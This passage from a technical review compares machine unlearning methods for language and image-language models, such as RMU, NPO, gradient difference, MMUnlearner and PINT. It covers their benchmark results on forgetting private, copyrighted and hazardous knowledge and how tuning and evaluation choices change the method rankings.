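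Their method, R2MU, applies RMU to the reasoning as well. It splits each forget document into segments, has the model reason about each one, and pushes the activations of these traces toward RMU's random vector. A further term holds activations on mathematical reasoning close to those of the original model:

$$L=L_{\text{RMU}}+\alpha L_{\text{trace}}+\beta L_{\text{math}}$$

The table shows why the last term matters. The reasoning column averages accuracy on two mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

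| Model and method | WMDP accuracy | Leaking traces | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 61.8% | 72.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R2MU without the math term | 32.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R2MU | 30.9% | 1.0% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 75.7% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R2MU without the math term | 31.0% | 0.8% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
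| 14B, R2MU | 30.7% | 0% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

A reasoning trace about a virus has much the same form as one about algebra, since both restate the question, try an idea and check it. Pushing every token of the virus trace toward noise probably damages the model's ability to carry out these steps, along with its knowledge of biology. MMLU would not have revealed the loss, since the score was almost the same with and without the math term. NPO did even more harm than RMU, reducing the 14-billion-parameter model's scores to zero on all three reasoning tests.

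However, R2MU's low leak rate may partly reflect broken output, because irrelevant text counts as safe and a model that writes gibberish about viruses scores perfectly. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, retested R2MU on R-TOFU and found that no answers leaked, but 95–100% of replies to questions about forgotten authors had broken down, typically repeating fragments without finishing the reasoning or giving an answer. Forgetting 20 authors also damaged other knowledge, lowering utility from 0.79 to 0.55. R2MU's math term protects only mathematical reasoning, so good mathematics scores don't guarantee coherent reasoning on other subjects, though other settings might have done better on biographies.

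Maccoby and Wang also reject R-TOFU's original scores as biased. The formula for answer forgetting suggests one way they could mislead. If a model invents a false genre for Hina Ameen in a fluent sentence, word overlap might be 0.5, similarity 0.8 and implication 0. The answer score would be only 0.38, even though the fact is gone. Maccoby and Wang instead asked a language model whether each answer still contained the correct fact. After gradient ascent, 81% of the model's answers about 20 forgotten authors still did, and the model invented nearly all the others. After training to reason its way to uncertainty, the model still gave the correct fact in 83.5% of answers.

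REDaCT corrects the model's reasoning at run time. A small classifier checks the reasoning trace sentence by sentence. At the first leak, the system cuts the trace, inserts a learned vector that makes a refusal likely, and has the model continue from there. With 20 authors to forget, every answer was a coherent refusal, and utility stayed at its original level. Response time rose by 5.9% on questions about forgotten authors and by 0.8% on the rest. REDaCT also kept forgotten facts out of every answer to new questions that drew on several of them at once.

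The classifier learned from traces about these same authors, so it would need new training data for each request. The knowledge also stays in the weights, as with other run-time methods. *STaR* (2026) tests another method on R-TOFU with the same 8-billion-parameter model, so much of the evidence on private facts in reasoning comes from one set of invented biographies.

### A face, a caption and a name

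A model that processes images usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. A user can try to get the same fact from such a model in several ways. For example, they could type Hina Ameen's name and ask about her genre, show a photo of her and ask the same question, or supply a photo with a caption that gives part of her biography. Unlearning may suppress the fact for one of these prompts but not the others.

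*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 500 invented people with synthetic portraits, plus 153 real celebrities as a control. Each person has seven questions with a picture and seven without. A further test set rewords the questions and shows the people the model was meant to forget from new angles, to check that it hasn't just stopped recognizing one photo.

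One study applied text-only unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B. When LLaVA had to forget 10% of the people in the dataset, gradient ascent was hardly selective: it reduced multiple-choice accuracy by 5.3 points on the forgotten people and 4.8 points on the retained ones. Gradient difference was more selective, with losses of 7.6 and 3.0 points. On Idefics2, gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 16.7 points on the forgotten people, but also by 9.4 points on the retained ones. Instructing LLaVA not to reveal private information barely changed its accuracy.

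Liu and colleagues also tested whether unlearning from text alone would remove what a model can tell from a picture. When they used gradient ascent on LLaVA, training on pictures and text together worked better for multiple-choice questions with pictures, but text-only training worked better when the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, even with a picture in the prompt. Text-only training also did more harm to written answers about people the model was supposed to remember, so part of its apparent advantage may be general damage to the model's writing.

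*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) added synthetic faces and captioned pictures, 3,770 in all, for the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset, and compared 11 methods with a retrained model. The retrained model scored 0.19 on the forgotten people and the original model scored 0.35, while both scored 0.51 on the retained people. DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer came closest to the retrained model, at 0.22 on the forgotten people and 0.48 on the retained people. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL penalty and RMU all scored zero on both groups, and NPO scored only 0.14 on the retained people. Several gentler methods, including plain refusal training, preserved the retained knowledge but removed almost none of the knowledge they were meant to remove. Unlearning pictures and text together worked better than unlearning either alone.

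RMU's complete failure is surprising because it preserves general ability well in text-only models. Dontsov and colleagues say that RMU is hard to adapt to several kinds of input. The CLEAR benchmark may also be unstable. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small changes to the learning rate or batch size on CLEAR often make a model collapse. Poorly chosen settings may therefore explain the zero scores as much as the methods do.

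### Losing the face or losing the facts

An overall forgetting score doesn't show whether a model has stopped recognizing a person or has lost the facts about them. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. Its goal is to make the model forget what a person looks like while keeping everything it can say about them when a user types their name.

They allow the forget loss to change a weight only if the weight matters at least as much to the target as to the knowledge they want to keep. If g_T is the gradient of the loss on pictures of the target and g_P the gradient on the knowledge to preserve, the condition is

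$$\frac{g_T^2}{g_P^2}\ge 1$$

The forget loss can update a weight whose gradient is 3 on the data to forget and 2 on the knowledge to preserve, but not one whose gradients are 2 and 3. The knowledge to preserve covers text-only questions about the forgotten people and pictures of other people.

The table shows accuracy on questions about the forgotten people in MLLMU-Bench. Each cell gives accuracy with a picture, then with text alone.

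| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8% / 38.4% | 55.2% / 55.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 43.2% / 32.5% | 50.4% / 46.7% |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% / 33.6% | 54.4% / 52.8% |
| NPO | 43.2% / 33.6% | 49.6% / 50.4% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% / 34.2% | 44.0% / 54.4% |

All the methods trained on questions with pictures, but gradient ascent reduced accuracy more on typed questions. On LLaVA, accuracy fell by 5.9 points without a picture and 2.6 points with one. The model can satisfy the forget loss by damaging its knowledge of the facts, without becoming worse at recognizing the face. MMUnlearner largely avoided the loss on typed questions on Qwen2-VL, but its accuracy on them still fell by 4.2 points on LLaVA. Its advantage comes partly from extra information, since the other methods' losses included no typed questions about the forgotten people.

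Whether MMUnlearner's result counts as success depends on the request. It suits someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a photo, but not someone who wants the model to forget their address, because the method is designed to preserve what the model can say about a person from their name. Those preserved facts would count as a failure to forget on MLLMU-Bench.

Researchers have also tried component-based methods on these models, as in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). *CUSE* (2026) uses counterfactual guidance and a form of self-distillation, and extends testing from private facts to copyrighted visual concepts.

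The harder settings can also occur together. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests unlearning in 7-billion-parameter models that reason about pictures. *MLUBench* (2026) applies repeated requests to models that process images and finds that both forgetting and general performance get steadily worse. Repeated unlearning with gradient difference visibly degraded LLaVA's answers. Even unlearning only text or only pictures could break the link between the two, after which the model's performance collapsed.

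## How the methods compare on selectivity and capability cost

Most papers that propose an unlearning method report that it beats older ones, but the models, data and tuning effort differ from paper to paper. Experiments that test several families of methods on the same model and data are better evidence of which method removes its target with the least damage. The best method still varies between these experiments, partly because stronger forgetting usually removes more of the knowledge the model should keep, and researchers have to decide how to weigh the two.

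### Comparing methods at equal utility

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about every invented author. At its default settings, method A lowers this to 5% for the forgotten authors and 70% for the others. Method B lowers it to 40% and 85%. Method A looks better because the gap between the two groups is 65 points, compared with 45 for method B. But a developer who needs the model to keep answering 85% of questions about the other authors has to run method A more gently, and the order may reverse:

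| Other authors' questions answered | Forgotten authors' questions answered, method A | Forgotten authors' questions answered, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 20% |
| 85% | 60% | 40% |

A trade-off curve shows how much of the target knowledge remains after unlearning at each level of retained knowledge. In this example, the curves for methods A and B cross, so A is better for a developer who can accept a retained-knowledge score of 70%, and B is better for one who needs 85%.

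Tracing a whole curve takes many training runs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, use a cheaper approach that mixes the weights of the original and unlearned models:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

Some studies compare methods by interpolating between the original model's weights and the unlearned model's weights. They raise α, the unlearned model's share of the mix, as far as they can while the model keeps most of its original score on retained data, then compare how much each method has removed. This needs only one training run per method, but it tests only models on a straight line between the two sets of weights, and a gentler training run might have reached a better compromise. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026)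 instead considers only checkpoints that keep at least 95% of the original utility.

The table gives extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B on TOFU after mixing. If a model needs the first three words of a ten-word answer before it can complete the rest exactly, the extraction strength is 0.7. Lower is better for the forgotten authors and higher is better for retained data.

| Method | 2 authors forgotten | 10 authors forgotten | 20 authors forgotten | Retained data, 20-author test |
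|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Refusal training | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Before mixing, plain gradient ascent scored close to zero on both forgotten and retained data, while NPO left much of the target data unforgotten. After mixing, gradient ascent with either a retain loss (gradient difference) or a KL penalty removed the most in each of the three tests. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have underrated these older methods. However, gradient difference led the 20-author test only when answers were scored on exact wording. On paraphrased answers, gradient difference, the KL version and NPO all scored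 0.12. RMU may have scored worse because it was applied at the 21st layer, since in earlier tests on Zephyr-7B it worked only in the early layers.

### One set of models, two rankings

*OpenUnlearning* tuned each of eight methods over 27 trials to remove knowledge of 20 TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-1B. Its forgetting score combines four measures of how well the model can still produce the answers. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches a retrained one on four membership tests, which try to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility, which covers related and general knowledge, with a fluency check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are harmonic means.

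| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Forgetting and utility only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
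| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranks first and gradient difference last when the ranking includes privacy, but gradient difference ranks first when privacy is excluded. The paper reports 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, although that model's forgetting and utility scores give 0.47 when privacy is excluded. Six of the eight methods score above 0.47, so the ranking without privacy is a poor guide for deletion requests, where the ideal is to match a retrained model. It is a better guide for removing hazardous knowledge, where that is not the goal.

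SimNPO's first place is also partly due to the tuning procedure. For each method, the researchers picked the run with the best combination of forgetting and utility, because a real developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favored runs that forgot more than the retrained model. SimNPO apparently had no run that scored above 0.49 on this criterion, so its selected run did not exceed the retrained model's forgetting by as much as the selected NPO and AltPO runs did. A wider search might have found a SimNPO run with stronger forgetting and a worse privacy score.

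*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) compares nine methods on TOFU and ranks them in a different order. SimNPO and RMU both kept a utility of about 0.35, but SimNPO left far more of the target content in the model, scoring 0.66 to RMU's 0.39.

### Retain losses on news articles

*MUSE* compared eight methods on Llama-2-7B at one learning rate. Training stopped after the first pass in which the model's knowledge of the retained articles fell below the retrained model's, or after ten passes if it never did. The benchmark doesn't measure fluency or general ability. The last column gives the estimated training time on eight A40 GPUs, calculated from the reported time per step and about 12 steps per pass.

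| Method | Passages reproduced | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy leakage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −100% | — |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% | — |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108% | 9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96% | 15 |
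| NPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% | 1 |
| NPO, retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 106% | 15 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | −96% | 19 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | −100% | 8 |
| Harry Potter method, run-time version | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 110% | 8 |

Gradient ascent and NPO performed almost the same on every measure when combined with a KL penalty, and both made the model unusable when run without a KL penalty or a retain loss. At these settings, the choice of retain term mattered more than the choice between these two forget losses. Gradient ascent with a retain loss was the only method that came close to the retrained model on forgotten knowledge, but it also removed half of what the model knew about the retained articles. Plain gradient ascent had nearly ideal privacy leakage, but the resulting model could not answer any questions.

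The results depended on which text was to be forgotten. On the Harry Potter novels, the run-time version of the Harry Potter method cut reproduction of passages from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the retrained model's 14.3. Knowledge of the novels fell only slightly, from 59.4 to 55.7, as did knowledge of the fan wiki, which the model was meant to retain, from 66.9 to 63.6. This could suit a publisher who only wants to stop the model from copying the text. On the news articles, the same method also removed knowledge of the articles, along with about half of what the model should have kept.

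### A competition on private data

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted unlearning code instead of finished models. The organizers ran the code on eight A100 GPUs, using documents the teams had not seen, and discarded runs that exceeded a time limit. The documents were invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real Wikipedia biographies. The code had to remove half of them from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and preserve the rest. There was no retrained model for comparison.

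The table gives the five leading entries. Each of the two document columns is an average of six scores from completing passages and answering questions. The membership score is 1 if an attacker can only guess whether the model was trained on a document, and 0 if the attacker can always tell.

| Team and method | Forgotten documents | Retained documents | Membership | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA: gradient difference with LoRA | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 44.3% |
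| ZJUKLAB: two NPO-based models, merged | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 47.1% |
| YNU: gradient difference with random labels | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 43.6% |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus: adaptive RMU on three layers | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 48.5% |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei: reciprocal of the training loss | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0 | 48.1% |

In the published breakdown, the document scores of ZJUKLAB and YNU match their combined scores only if the two rows are swapped, so the table here swaps them.

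The final score was the average of a combined document score, the membership score and MMLU accuracy. AILS-NTUA won with 0.71, compared with 0.49 for ZJUKLAB. Without the membership test, ZJUKLAB would have beaten AILS-NTUA by 0.71 to 0.64. Another entry, SHA256, trained only the first five layers and had a slightly higher final score than AILS-NTUA. The organizers disqualified it because its MMLU accuracy was 27.5%, below the 37.1% cutoff for general ability.

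The winning entry also reduced the model's general capability. MMLU accuracy fell from 49.4% to 44.3%, and the model reportedly produced garbage tokens on some prompts. But its membership score was high, in sharp contrast to the poor result for gradient difference in *OpenUnlearning*. The team had mixed small chunks of the forget set with a much larger amount of retained text. The privacy score of the gradient difference loss therefore depends on how a developer applies it.

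*LUME* ran simpler versions of these methods on the competition's data. Gradient ascent reduced general ability the most, followed by the KL version, gradient difference and NPO. But the first three reduced the membership attack to the level of guessing, while NPO left it highly successful after ten passes. NPO's smaller loss of general ability may partly reflect weaker forgetting, and testing this would require comparing the methods at equal forgetting.

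### Full trade-off curves

In November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next* compared seven methods on eight tests, giving every method the same training budget on each test. It tried about 2,400 settings, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. For each method, it kept the best trade-offs between forgetting and utility and measured the area under the resulting curve. An area of 1 means a method reached the target level of forgetting without losing any utility.

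The paper's own method, PINT, had the highest average area at 0.95, while no other method exceeded 0.90. PINT tries to make the model's final activations uninformative about the next token in the forget set. For m tokens, it lowers a measure of statistical dependence,

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)$$

where each entry of K measures how similar two activations are, each entry of L is 1 if the next tokens are the same and 0 if not, and H subtracts averages. The measure is large when similar activations tend to precede the same token. RMU also removes this dependence if it moves all the activations to one point, but PINT lets them differ as long as the differences don't predict the next token.

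PINT's clearest advantage was in removing the influence of training examples poisoned with random noise, which a statistical test can detect. After PINT, the test could no longer detect the poison, and the model kept 91% of its original utility, compared with 63% for the best alternative. PINT's lead was less consistent elsewhere, although it was best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight tests. It reduced Llama-3-70B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The paper doesn't compare PINT with other methods at that model size.

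UNDIAL and NPO had higher utility on TOFU than the original model. Both methods trained on retained answers that also appear in TOFU's utility test, so the increase doesn't show that unlearning improved the model's general ability. The paper counts any utility above the original as 100% when it calculates the areas.

### What tuning can change

Gradient ascent did much better on these curves than in the main *MUSE* comparison, where one pass of about 12 steps wiped out the model's knowledge. *Forget What Comes Next* found that tuned gradient ascent could reduce word-for-word copying of the news articles to the retrained model's level while keeping 83% of the original utility, compared with 68% for RMU and 91% for PINT. Removing knowledge of what the articles report was much harder. With every method, the model lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles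 as poorly as the retrained model did.

The learning rate is often the first thing to adjust. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that higher learning rates generally reduced accuracy on the forget set but destroyed utility. A learning rate that works for one model or dataset may not work for another. With the same learning rate and ten passes, the baseline methods in Ramakrishna and colleagues' competition removed too much from the 7-billion-parameter model and too little from the 1-billion-parameter one. *Learning What to Forget* cites earlier work in which methods needed much lower learning rates to remain stable on RWKU than on a question-and-answer dataset. In models that process images, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* found that many settings made models forget the knowledge they were meant to keep as much as the target. After a separate search for each method's settings, the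 best methods became much more selective.

Stopping at the right time can matter as much as choosing another loss. When Wang and colleagues used the KL version to remove ten authors, tuning the stopping point lowered extraction strength from 0.10 to 0.02 and improved the score on retained data from 0.72 to 0.79. Temperature scaling, which rescales the logits during training, lowered extraction strength from 0.28 to 0.07 with 20 authors. That was below gradient difference's 0.10, but it also retained less. With ten authors, temperature scaling made forgetting slightly worse.

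The random seed, which affects details like the order of examples, adds a smaller uncertainty. Over three seeds, PINT's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions varied by about 0.9 points either way. *MUSE* reports confidence intervals, but they come from resampling the test questions and don't cover differences between training runs. A lead of a point or less in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

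Tuning usually adds more computation than using a slower method. In *MUSE*, a step of NPO with a KL penalty took 2.2 times as long as a step of plain gradient ascent. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports that finding good settings can take up to seven rounds of tuning. *OpenUnlearning* used 27 trials per method, which would take almost seven hours at the 15 minutes it gives for an experiment on the small model.

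### Damage to closely related facts

RMU shows most clearly why developers should measure related knowledge separately from general ability. Of the competition's five leading entries, RMU's had the highest MMLU accuracy but the lowest score on retained documents. *Forget What Comes Next* tested this weakness more directly. It taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then made it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on the occupations to nearly chance. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU and to 97% with PINT. Tuning RMU's layers and other settings did not bring it level with PINT.

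This is probably because RMU pushes all forget-set activations toward one point, and questions about a person's occupation and major both contain the person's name. The damage may be acceptable when the target is hazardous biology and the developer can do without related knowledge, but it is a serious drawback when the goal is to delete one detail about a person.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) suggests that narrow tests miss this kind of damage in other methods too. On a broader set of questions, every method it tested appeared to have removed less of the target knowledge and more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Training on broader data improved both forgetting and retention for every method except RMU.

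Differences between gradient-based and preference-based methods are less consistent. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), gradient difference lowered Llama-3.1-8B's forget score by 6.3 points and its retain score by 1.5, while NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. On Qwen3-8B, gradient difference, the KL version and NPO all lowered the forget score by 22 to 27 points and the retain score by 11 to 24. Gradient difference looks more selective on Llama, but it lowered the forget score much less than NPO did, so we can't tell which method would lower the retain score less at the same level of forgetting.

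The rankings could change again if the methods were also compared on durability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that attacks on a model's weights and activations reveal weaknesses that ordinary testing can miss.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Most comparisons change the forget loss, the retain term and the tuning at once. A better experiment would combine every forget loss with every retain term on one model and give each combination the same number of tuning trials. Researchers would choose settings on one set of questions and report full trade-off curves on another. The second set should include questions about other facts about the same people, a general exam and a check for incoherent answers. This would show, for instance, whether NPO still has an advantage over gradient ascent when both have a well-tuned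 KL penalty.

Testing every combination of six forget losses and three retain terms, with 27 trials per combination and three seeds per trial, would require 1,458 runs. *Forget What Comes Next* averaged about 50 minutes of H100 time per setting, so the experiment would take roughly 1,200 H100-hours, less than that paper used. Adding a retrained model would take little extra compute if the target were invented facts learned in fine-tuning. For facts learned during original training, researchers would probably need a small model with public training data.
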